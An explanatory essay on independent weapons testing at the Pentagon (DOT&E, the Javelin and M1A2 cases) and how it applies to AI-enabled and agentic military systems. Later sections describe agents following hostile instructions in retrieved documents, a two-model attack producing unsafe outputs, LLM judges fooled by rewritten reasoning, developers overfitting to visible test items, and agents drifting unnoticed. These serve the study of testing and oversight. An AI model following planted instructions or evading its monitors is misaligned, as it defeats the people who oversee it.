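# Developmental and Operational Testing as a Model for Independent AI Testing

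## How do developmental and operational testing differ, and why is one of them independent?

The United States Department of Defense tests a new weapon in two ways before buying it in quantity. The contractor and the government run developmental testing while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the design against its specifications. Operational testing is a field trial in which ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions, to learn whether it works for its mission. Each military service has an operational test agency that is separate from the program developing the weapon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office created by Congress, has overseen those agencies since 1983. This arrangement is relevant to artificial intelligence because the Pentagon now buys AI-enabled systems too, and because AI development raises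 the same question Congress faced in 1983 about whether the people who build a system should also judge it.

*Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* (Stimson Center, 2025) gives the example of a contract that calls for an aircraft able to reach 35,000 feet. In a developmental test, a test pilot flies the prototype to see whether it reaches that altitude, then moves on to speed or some other parameter. Operational testers ask broader questions about effectiveness and suitability. Effectiveness is whether a normal unit can accomplish its mission with the aircraft. Suitability covers reliability, maintenance, safety and whatever else determines whether troops can keep using it in the field.

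An aircraft can meet its specifications and still be ineffective in its missions. The Navy first planned to run the operational test of its P-8A, a patrol plane for hunting submarines, by checking that it could fly a set distance with a set payload. *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, an article by POGO, an advocacy group that defends the testing office, reports that DOT&E rejected the plan because it left out submarine hunting and reconnaissance. Fleet exercises then tested both, and the director judged the aircraft not effective for reconnaissance or for searching wide areas for submarines.

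### One missile's route to full production

The Javelin, an anti-tank missile that a soldier can carry, went through the whole process in the 1990s. GAO's review *Test and Evaluation* (1997) describes much of what happened. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, is Congress's auditor.

The contractor runs a weapon's first tests. Its engineers test components and then the assembled system, compare the results with the contract, and return to the design after a failure. Government developmental testers then check whether the system meets its technical criteria well enough to go on to an operational test, with specialists still handling the equipment. A bad result should delay the operational test, but it doesn't always. GAO cites a 1996 finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that 4 of 15 systems were not ready for operational testing, because tests often started on a scheduled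 date rather than when the system was ready.

Low-rate initial production normally comes next. The contractor builds a small first batch, which gives operational testers real production articles to test. Programs can begin this step without a verdict from operational testing, and GAO complained that they often began it after too little testing. The Javelin was unusual because its initial operational test took place in 1993, before low-rate production, so the Army could act on the results before the contractor started building.

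In operational tests, soldiers replace the specialists, and the service's operational test agency runs the tests. The Army concluded from the 1993 results that the Javelin was suitable for combat, but DOT&E disagreed. It excluded reliability data from before the operational test because it judged that the conditions had not been realistic. Without those data, the reusable launch unit missed its reliability criteria. The Army made numerous changes to the launcher and missile before low-rate production began.

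By the time of the 1997 decision on full production, the Army had made more than 50 design changes since the operational test. It considered passing technical tests sufficient assurance and had planned the next operational test for 1998, over a year after full production was to start. DOT&E and the Army's own operational test agency both insisted on testing before full production. For the 1996 tests, DOT&E also required soldiers to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. Missiles carried this way then failed to leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger. The cause was an external restraining pin and its wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. While working on the test plan, DOT&E had also noticed that the Army had no written tactics for the Javelin.

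In the last step, which involves no testing, a Pentagon board weighs the developmental results and the operational test reports along with cost and changes in the threat, and the under secretary for acquisition then decides, according to the National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998). The under secretary can approve full production, send the weapon back for more work or end the program.

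### How Congress came to create the office

In the 1960s each service tested its own weapons with little supervision. Test agencies often reported to the organizations that developed the weapons, and results almost never went directly to decision-makers. In 1971 Congress passed Public Law 92-156, which required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress. The Deputy Secretary of Defense then ordered each service to assign operational testing to a field command that was independent of the developers and the eventual users and reported to the service's chief of staff. Today's operational test agencies grew out of that order.

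This did not remove the conflict of interest, since a service test agency still belongs to the service that wants the weapon. Conflicts also remained higher up. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, published in July 1983, the Heritage Foundation complained that the official with overall responsibility for operational testing reported to an under secretary in charge of both developing and testing weapons. Heritage also described tests that used easy targets and officials who lowered performance standards after poor results. A month earlier, in its testimony *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, GAO had told Congress that the data sheets Congress received from the Pentagon left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses.

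The National Research Council explains the pattern by incentives, without assuming bad faith. A program manager wins promotion by getting the program to its next milestone, and so has a reason to keep bad news from legislators who might cancel it. This incentive was a main reason Congress passed the 1983 law. Senator David Pryor, who led the effort, compared the existing system to letting students write, monitor and grade their own exam. The Senate adopted Pryor's amendment 91 to 5 over the Pentagon's opposition.

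GAO found in 1987 that the new office, DOT&E, had observed too few tests and had often copied its "independent" reports word for word from service documents. DOT&E officials agreed and blamed understaffing. That explanation has some relevance again, because the Defense Secretary cut the office's staff by more than half in May 2025, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

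### What independence means in the statutes

Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code establishes the position of director, and PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces it with the December 2025 amendments. The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President can also remove the director, whose only protection is that the President must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

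In 1993 Congress struck from the statute the words that had the director reporting directly to the Secretary of Defense, though many accounts still describe that arrangement. Under wording Congress added in 1994, the director may give views directly to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary "without obtaining the approval or concurrence of any other official". The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition. They may advise on developmental testing but can have no responsibility for it, which keeps them from later judging a design they helped through its early trials. They also have access to all Pentagon records and data the director considers necessary, and can place observers at any operational test.

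One recent amendment seems inconsistent with the others. Since December 2025, the director's first listed duty has been to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. It is hard to say how much this will matter, but the office is valuable because it does not share the acquisition system's interest in cost and schedule.

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. That testing may not begin until DOT&E has approved the plan and its funding in writing, and computer modeling or simulation alone does not count. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except to the extent that the Pentagon plans to have them operate, maintain or support the system in combat. A contractor that helped develop the system may not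 help set the criteria for collecting data or evaluating performance. After the test, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable. Congress must receive exactly the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments.

Funding is a weakness in this arrangement because the program under test pays for the test. The National Research Council observed that programs in serious trouble may have the smallest test budgets, because they need the funds for development. It recommended giving DOT&E access to a reserve fund for extra tests, subject to the Secretary's approval in each case.

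Service personnel carry out operational tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, watches the tests and analyzes the data. Readers often misunderstand this division, and the Stimson Center article introduces the director as "the person charged with combat testing" before explaining later that service personnel run the tests. Another common mistake is to treat the director's report as a veto. Section 4171 requires the director to give an opinion, though even the National Research Council wrote of a legal requirement that the director "certify" a system. The final decision has to wait until Congress has the report, but the report does not have to be favorable. DOT&E's firmest power is its earlier approval of the test plan, because the operational test cannot begin without an approved plan and full production cannot begin without the test.

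### What the oversight changed

For the 1997 review, GAO studied 13 weapon programs and interviewed 12 action officers at DOT&E and 27 at the service test agencies. DOT&E's involvement led to more testing in eight of the programs, more realistic testing in nine, and changes to data collection or analysis in seven. DOT&E reached a different conclusion from the service in five programs, often a less favorable one, and pressed for further operational tests after the production decision in six.

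Some of the changes were simple. DOT&E had the Air Force keep engineering and developmental-test staff out of the crews testing a radar upgrade for its AWACS surveillance planes, so that the crews resembled those who would fly the planes. The Air Force thought a large parachute drop from the C-17 transport was unnecessary before the production decision, but DOT&E insisted on one. Testing showed that turbulence behind C-17s flying in close formation could make parachutes collapse.

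GAO chose the cases partly because DOT&E and the service agencies had identified them as programs that DOT&E had affected, so the cases cannot show how often oversight makes a difference. GAO also said that its method could not establish whether the extra testing was worth its cost. The cases do show fairly well the kinds of things that service testers were willing to skip without oversight.

They also show that the Pentagon can overrule DOT&E, which has no veto. The M1A2 tank went through its initial operational test in 1993. It missed its reliability threshold and used 15 percent more fuel, its turret moved without a command, and its .50-caliber machine gun fired inadvertently. Army testers still found the tank suitable. DOT&E found it unsuitable and unsafe, but the Pentagon approved full production. However, in a letter sent to Congress with DOT&E's report, the Secretary of Defense required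 more testing, which the Army had called unnecessary. In 1995 the turret moved by itself again and the testers suspended the trial. When they resumed in July 1996, after further design changes, the safety problems were gone. The C-17 and the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft also went into full production after unfavorable reports. Joint STARS had met 18 of 71 performance criteria.

GAO found other weaknesses. The services disputed DOT&E's authority over tests that follow the production decision, and Congress had no right to a detailed report on those tests. Between 1990 and 1997, DOT&E's authorized staff fell from 48 to 41 while the number of programs it oversaw rose from 186 to 219. Its staff had also begun to sit on the program managers' planning teams, where one officer reported being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30.

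### Whether separate phases slow weapons down

Critics of the split have long complained that operational testers arrive late, find serious faults when fixing them is expensive, and so delay the weapon. A presidential commission said in 1986 that the two kinds of testing had become "too divorced". In 1995 members of Congress tried to abolish DOT&E, which Pryor protested in a speech in the Congressional Record (1995). In 2023 Christopher Collins, then a senior official for developmental testing, and Kenneth Senechal argued that testing in sequence leads to late discovery of faults, and proposed a single "continuum". The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed in 2024 putting both kinds of testing under one official.

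GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) supports part of this. The Pentagon expected its major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in GAO's 2019 count. GAO found that leading companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the product and collect user feedback throughout. The Pentagon's test policies for the two acquisition routes that receive most of the money largely lacked these practices. In nearly half of the programs GAO examined, officials had not consulted testers when drawing up the acquisition strategy.

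However, GAO does not conclude that testing causes the delays. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because programs begin with unrealistic promises that tests later expose. When the Pentagon and the Navy objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing in a draft, GAO clarified that the delays have several causes. GAO also did not measure how much time separate phases add, since it mostly compared policies with good practice.

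According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the services, which had every reason to complain, named 42 of the 454 programs that DOT&E oversaw from 2010 to 2014 as having significant disputes over operational testing. GAO examined ten of the worst and found considerable cost or schedule effects in three, according to its slides in the archive of the industry association NDIA. These figures cover disputes with DOT&E but not any delay from running the phases in sequence, so they address only half of the complaint.

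Late testing is also partly the programs' choice. Navy operational testers told GAO in the 2025 review that many programs put off testing while they deal with other problems. The Army wanted to hold the Javelin's operational test later than DOT&E did. In the Stimson Center article, Dan Grazier makes a similar point about the F-35 fighter, which had 871 open deficiencies in 2020. He blames a needlessly complex design and an unrealistic schedule, and warns that testers who join the development effort will gain a stake in its success.

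Sharing the data but keeping the judgment separate would meet the complaint without giving up the independent verdict. The National Research Council made the statistical case for pooling evidence across phases. For a missile that should come within lethal range of its target 80 percent of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points with 90 percent confidence takes 1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² firings, or about 174. If the Pentagon is buying only 1,000 missiles, correcting for the limited stock lowers the number to about 148, which is still 15 percent of the arsenal. No one will approve that many firings, so evaluators need data from earlier tests.

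Operational testers can start early, too. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2014 that new problems turned up at the highest rate in small operational tests held before the initial operational test, at about two significant problems per program. But someone has to decide which early data to trust. DOT&E and the Army disagreed about this on the Javelin, and the launch unit would have passed under the Army's choice of data.

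In December 2025 Congress enacted a version of the merger. Section 218 of that year's defense act, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, creates an alternative pathway for programs that the Secretary designates and for new programs involving software and certain hardware. Each program on this pathway has one strategy covering both kinds of testing and is exempt from the initial operational test. DOT&E still evaluates these programs independently and gets unrestricted access to the raw data, but it may not require any particular test or approve plans in advance.

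The new pathway takes more authority from DOT&E than data-sharing requires. The Javelin's faulty pin was found after DOT&E made soldiers carry the missiles before firing them. Under the new pathway, DOT&E could point out that nobody had tried this, but it could not order the trial. The Secretary must report to Congress by December 2028 on whether the pathway has sped up delivery and improved the weapons.

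## What changes when the system under test contains AI?

The Army could trace the Javelin's launch failures to a faulty pin, but testers can rarely trace a machine-learning model's failures to a single part. A training process, rather than a developer, derives the model's decision rules from examples, and the model can have millions or billions of parameters with no obvious meaning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and developers change the systems often.

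Testers have never tried a conventional missile in every situation, so they have always relied on inference. If a missile works at 10 degrees and at 30, it will most likely work at 20. This kind of inference is weaker for a learned model, so each test result supports fewer conclusions about untested cases. The guidebook excludes older kinds of AI, in which people write the rules, from this concern because ordinary software testing can handle them.

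### How the Pentagon divides the work

Pentagon documents often group test, evaluation, verification and validation under the acronym TEVV. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation assesses those data against criteria. Verification establishes whether the system meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it serves its purpose.

The Pentagon divides AI testing into developmental and operational testing, much as it does for missiles. The guidebook comes from the office responsible for developmental testing and advises government test teams. The rules for operational testing are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E issued in December 2024. The services and program managers must follow them. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the rules apply to new programs, and to older ones only when they update their test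 plans.

The guidebook recommends that testers join while developers are still refining the model, help write requirements that can be tested in practice, and help work out how troops will use the system. Developmental testers can work this closely with the designers because someone else will judge the system in operational testing. The guidebook also recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system.

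### Four datasets and who may see them

The Department of Defense manual carries the separation into the data, with four datasets for each AI model.

| Dataset | Use | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers, with access for operational testers |
| Validation | Developers check the model's learning and tune its settings | Developers, with access for operational testers |
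| Test | Shows what the trained model can and can't do | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Shows how the model performs under operational conditions | Testers, never developers |

The validation data come from the same population as the training data, and the test data may too. When developers and testers share the test dataset, they evaluate the model consistently. The independent test dataset has no items in common with the others. It must represent operational conditions, allow for erroneous inputs, and include both familiar and new kinds of examples.

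A developer who can see the test items can raise the score without making the model better in the field, even without intending to cheat. Someone who picks the best of twenty versions by their scores on a visible dataset will tend to pick one that happens to suit those items. Withholding the independent dataset from developers prevents this, roughly as the law keeps a contractor from setting the criteria for an operational test. Developers can still use the shared test dataset to find faults, while testers judge the model on the withheld one.

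Operational testers, by contrast, have wide access to the developers' materials. The program manager must give them the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organizations are supposed to help write contracts that also secure access to the trained model and the training methods. Testers need this access to check that no item appears in both the training and test data, and to see which conditions the developers neglected.

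The arrangement has some weak points. The program manager and the test agency appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data, but the manual does not define the role or require the agent to be independent of the program. The manual is also ambiguous about which data to withhold. One paragraph has developers and testers share the test datasets, and a later one directs the test agencies to withhold "the test datasets". The later paragraph presumably means the independent datasets, but a contractor could argue otherwise. Secrecy also protects the test less over time, because developers learn something from every score testers report. After enough rounds of retraining, they may have fitted the model to data they never saw. The manual provides for the independent dataset to grow over time, which should slow this down.

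### A classifier that passes at the factory

A withheld dataset can still give misleading results if it contains the wrong mix of conditions. In an invented example, a classifier that identifies vehicles in images is right 98% of the time in clear conditions and 60% of the time in degraded conditions such as smoke or fog. The developer's data are 90% clear and 10% degraded, but images in the field are 40% clear and 60% degraded.

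Developer's mix: 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 60% = 94.2%

Field mix: 0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 60% = 75.2%

The error rate rises from 5.8% to 24.8% with no change in the model. If the contract requires 90% accuracy, the classifier passes on the developer's data and fails in the field. Conditions in the field would have to be clear about 79% of the time for it to pass.

A secret dataset with the developer's 90/10 mix would also have produced 94.2%, so the independent dataset has to resemble field conditions as well as stay secret. Someone has to estimate those conditions. To address this, the manual has test agencies define measures of how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. Reporting the 98% and the 60% separately also helps, because a commander could then decide not to rely on the classifier in fog.

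### From the model to the crew

Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testing "may include" tests of the model alone but "must include" tests of the model inside the complete system. Developers may compress a model to fit a vehicle's computer, for example, which can change how the model behaves. A system may also contain several models, whose combined output nobody has seen until they run together. The manual also calls for attacks on the system, including attempts to poison its data or deceive it.

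Testers then have to add operators and evaluate whether the operators can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time to prevent harm. Operators can catch a poor classifier's mistakes if they are alert, but they may also switch off a good one if they distrust it.

Something like the latter happened when DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested AI for dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft. In simulation the AI easily beat a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. The aircraft carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security,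 a think tank, says that many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the developers in simulation led the test pilots to shut the AI off and end the test.

The Air Force's account sounds different. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Both accounts can be true if the shutdowns came on earlier flights, but Wallin gives no dates. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the engagements began with defensive maneuvers and built up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet.

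The simulated win was evidence of how well the AI could maneuver against an opponent, but not of whether a person in the cockpit would let it continue. Even the live flights provide only partial evidence on that, because the safety pilots were highly experienced test pilots and pilots in an ordinary squadron might react differently.

### What the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known correct answers, as with the vehicle classifier. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a sequence of choices toward a goal in a changing and perhaps hostile environment, as in a dogfight. Generative AI includes the large language models behind chatbots. The guidebook also leaves generative AI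 and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases.

The Pentagon had not amended the manual by July 2026, when the renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave the original date and no change number. Meanwhile, the military has begun using the excluded kinds of AI. The projects examined in GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, included agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

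These systems are subject to operational testing despite the exclusion. DOT&E explains that the Pentagon's general instruction on such testing covers everything bought through the defense acquisition system. But the testers have no AI-specific procedures, and no rule in the manual entitles them to a dataset the developers have never seen.

*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O’Brien, 2025) provides some of the missing method. It proposes experiments for language-model systems that answer questions from a set of documents. Testers would vary the users, the wording of their questions and the condition of the documents. They would include questions that rest on a false premise, to see whether the model corrects the user. They would also include questions that the documents can't answer, where the right response is "I don't know". O’Brien, a data scientist at a defense contractor,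 compares the standard benchmarks of industry and academia to developmental testing. These benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but a good score often doesn't predict how well a system will support a particular user's work.

### How long a test result lasts

O'Brien also recommends repeating the experiments as the system updates. A second invented example shows how much testing that could take. Suppose that a component must fail in fewer than 1% of uses. If its true failure rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need enough trials that a component failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

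0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 trials without a failure. If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need 473 trials. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995 trials without a failure.

If the developer updates the model after trial 150, the remaining 149 trials are the only direct evidence about the new version, and they support only the claim that it fails less than 2% of the time. The testers can count the earlier trials if they have good reason to think the update did not change the relevant behavior, but that is hard to show for a learned model.

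Correlated trials weaken the result in a less visible way. The formula assumes that trials are independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials. A clean record would then show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Real runs will usually fall between full independence and this extreme. Running software thousands of times in simulation is cheap, but it mostly adds trials of the kind that misled people about the dogfighting AI.

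Frequent updates make this an ongoing problem. In the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects updates within "hours and days, not months and years". He suggests that fighting units might need their own qualified AI testers. Soldiers who will depend on a system have good reason to test it honestly, but they would still need someone to supply test data the developer hasn't seen.

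The Department of Defense manual extends operational testing past fielding. The program manager must set criteria for when to test again, and testers must support monitoring that can detect drift in the incoming data. But the manual gives no figure for how much change is too much, so each program sets its own. DOT&E may also keep AI-enabled programs under oversight longer, until it has a proven process for testing updates.

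### Agents and the assumptions behind testing

An AI agent combines a model with memory, software tools and a control loop, so that it can take many steps toward a goal. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, studied whether existing test methods can support confidence in agents that help commanders direct their forces. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then worked out what the practices take for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions:

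1. Testers can sort the system's possible behavior into classes and sample from each. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit, and also to move the unit screening the main attack an hour before it starts. A test plan might class both as reassignments and try only the harmless one.
2. Testers can specify the inputs in advance. An agent chooses its own sources, and a document it retrieves may contain hostile instructions that it then follows.
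3. The set of connected tools and systems is fixed before deployment. An agent's can grow afterwards.
4. Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Each step of an agent's run feeds the next, so early variation can change everything that follows.
5. Evidence remains valid until someone declares a change to the system. An agent with memory changes as it works, under the same version number.
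6. The objective stays fixed. An agent may reorder priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the two can look identical from outside.
7. Tests of the components are a guide to the whole. Three agents may produce sound plans for supply, strikes and intelligence collection that assume different positions for the same forces.
8. A human operator can understand the system and step in before it causes harm. When recommendations arrive quickly and are usually right, approval can become routine.

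Some of these assumptions don't fully hold for conventional weapons either. The Army kept changing the Javelin after its first operational test, but each change was a decision that someone could identify and test. A shipboard AI agent that carries its own inferences from one watch to the next changes without anyone deciding to change it. No one reports a change, so the system is still recorded as unchanged while the test evidence goes out of date.

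The case for the eight assumptions rests mostly on reasoning about how agents and test methods work. Richard and colleagues did not test any agents, and they relied on public documents, so classified programs may already have dealt with some of these problems. Experiments they cite support parts of the argument. In one, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. This is good evidence against relying on component tests, though the experiment did not involve a command system.

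The study concludes that the public record can't support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably in command and control. As testing methods mature, they could support narrower claims, such as that an agent works in a defined role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads and weather their cars can handle. Showing this is harder in war because an enemy will try to push the system outside those conditions.

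Besides judging an agent's final answer, evaluators could check its recorded actions for a wrong tool or an unsafe order of steps. They might use another language model as the judge, but such judges are easy to fool. In one experiment the study cites, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by as much as 90%. A firmer safeguard is software that checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent can carry them out. This works only for rules that can be stated precisely, such as which actions need prior authorization.

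Testers can measure how much an agent's behavior normally varies by running it repeatedly from the same starting memory and settings. They need that baseline to recognize drift later. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified, feed it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its behavior with that of the agent in service. Richard and colleagues would also define when test evidence expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The decision to field an agent would then stay open for as long as it is in use.

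They make no comparable proposal for the operator's ability to supervise. That would require studies of human operators and a measured baseline of the agent's behavior for judging whether operators trust it too much or too little. They argue that until criteria for supervision exist, a promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator supervises.

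## Does military adoption of AI bypass independent testing?

Generative models and AI agents are central to the Pentagon's current plans for AI, but its testing manual does not cover them. Critics argue that the military is adopting these systems without the independent testing that Congress set up in 1983.

In 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded four contracts for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Soon afterward, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the time allowed for these awards, and that the models would probably fall short of the usual defense thresholds. She also pointed to Grok, a model from the contractor xAI, which had praised Hitler after the company changed its standing instructions.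 Vendors can make such changes at any time, including after a model has been tested.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a broader argument about risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy experts should measure such risks and let others decide what is acceptable. No one has agreed on a threshold for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the AI industry has set its own, citing an arms race with China to justify lower standards. Lowering standards is different from skipping a test. The Pentagon approved full production of the M1A2 tank even though DOT&E had found it unsafe after its operational test.

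Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, are less critical of the Pentagon. They think many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago, but that it is adopting AI faster than it can evaluate it. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer to fluent recommendations that come with precise coordinates, or may stop using a model because nobody has worked out where it fails.

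"Bypass" can mean several things. The law may never have required an independent test, officials may have waived a rule requiring one, there may be too few testers, or a particular system may have gone into use untested. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Systems the law never covered

The 1983 law stops a major weapon program from going past low-rate production before its operational test. A subscription to a language model has no production line, and it may cost far too little to count as a major program. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that independent assessment has "always been" a core requirement for military systems, which overstates the law. DefenseScoop notes that some experimental and research contracts may not require testing. Khlaaf replies that the Pentagon announced the frontier contracts as a way to address critical national security challenges,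 so they should not count as mere experiments. That seems right, but the label matters in practice because a prototype can pass into daily use without anyone deciding that the experiment is over.

The middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for prototyping and fielding systems, and it is exempt from many of the rules for major programs. It also falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate, according to Military Times (2026). DOT&E can still choose to oversee middle-tier programs, and it received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier programs. DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programs, told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. GAO reported this as a concern but did not name a program that had done it.

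The Pentagon commonly buys AI through another route, the software acquisition pathway. Programs on this pathway must write a test strategy, and they build, test and release software in short cycles with users involved. GAO found in December 2025 that test policies for this pathway were closer to good commercial practice than those for major programs. So software bought this way is tested, though not necessarily by anyone independent.

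The pathway is weaker on problems specific to AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two hypothetical programs, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the pathway's planning phase. For each document or decision required of the program office, they checked whether official guidance would help. The core guidance had little or nothing on managing training data, tracing model versions, deciding when to retrain or handling drift. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but a program office has to know to look for them. The study examined policy documents, so it can't show how real programs behave.

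Pentagon policy requires operational testing more widely than the law does, but for most programs the service's own agency runs the test without DOT&E. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says a program can go on the oversight list because of its cost, because Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical capability. An AI targeting tool could easily qualify on the last two grounds. But the Pentagon can waive testing requirements that rest on its own policy.

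### Rules the Pentagon can waive

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The board therefore can't waive the 1983 law, but it apparently can waive the AI testing manual, including the rule that testers keep a dataset the developers never see, because the manual is departmental policy and the strategy doesn't exempt it. No public list of the board's waivers appears to exist.

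It is also a problem that one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, oversees both the office that has to deliver AI quickly and the board that can waive tests of it. That office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has reported to the under secretary since August 2025, according to GAO's October 2026 report. The Heritage Foundation criticized much the same arrangement in 1983.

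Hegseth also told the AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The wording calls for a schedule that makes such deployment possible, which is slightly weaker than the requirement Kane and Chaudhry describe, to adopt frontier models within 30 days. Still, a three-month test now conflicts with a stated purchasing goal. Thirty days is plenty for thousands of automated trials but probably too short for a field trial with ordinary units, especially with eight vendors releasing new versions.

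The strategy has a substitute for formal testing, which Hegseth calls "continuous field experimentation". Operators get the software early, report back within days, and receive updates quickly. Like an operational test, this involves ordinary users and realistic conditions, but no independent person designs the trial or judges the result. The measures Hegseth ordered are speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission. Usage is a poor guide to accuracy if operators trust a system too much.

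Hegseth came close to setting a risk threshold when he wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that the military is lowering its standards, but not their claim about who decides, because a cabinet official made this judgment. He did so without giving a number or any public deliberation.

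The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, followed on June 5. In it, President Trump called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ordered that testing, evaluation, validation and verification "shall be implemented". The public text sets no deadline for deploying new models, although Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum mandates deployment within a month. The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy. A classified annex was to follow, so the public text may not contain the whole policy.

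Kane and Chaudhry also object that the memorandum makes no particular office responsible for ensuring that the systems are reliable. That is mostly fair. Trump gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard TEVV methods for White House review. The deadline fell on October 3. The order does not require an independent body to apply those methods. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

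One provision addresses Khlaaf's worry about Grok by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no vendor can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers could then at least learn when their results might be out of date. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order issued the same week as signs that the administration is becoming more cautious. The public text supports a narrower reading on testing, because it doesn't waive any existing tests or create an independent one.

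### A smaller testing office

Hegseth's order of May 27, 2025 cut DOT&E from 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30 and ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The office has since recovered a little, and the posts in GAO's table for January 2026 add up to 45. Its oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

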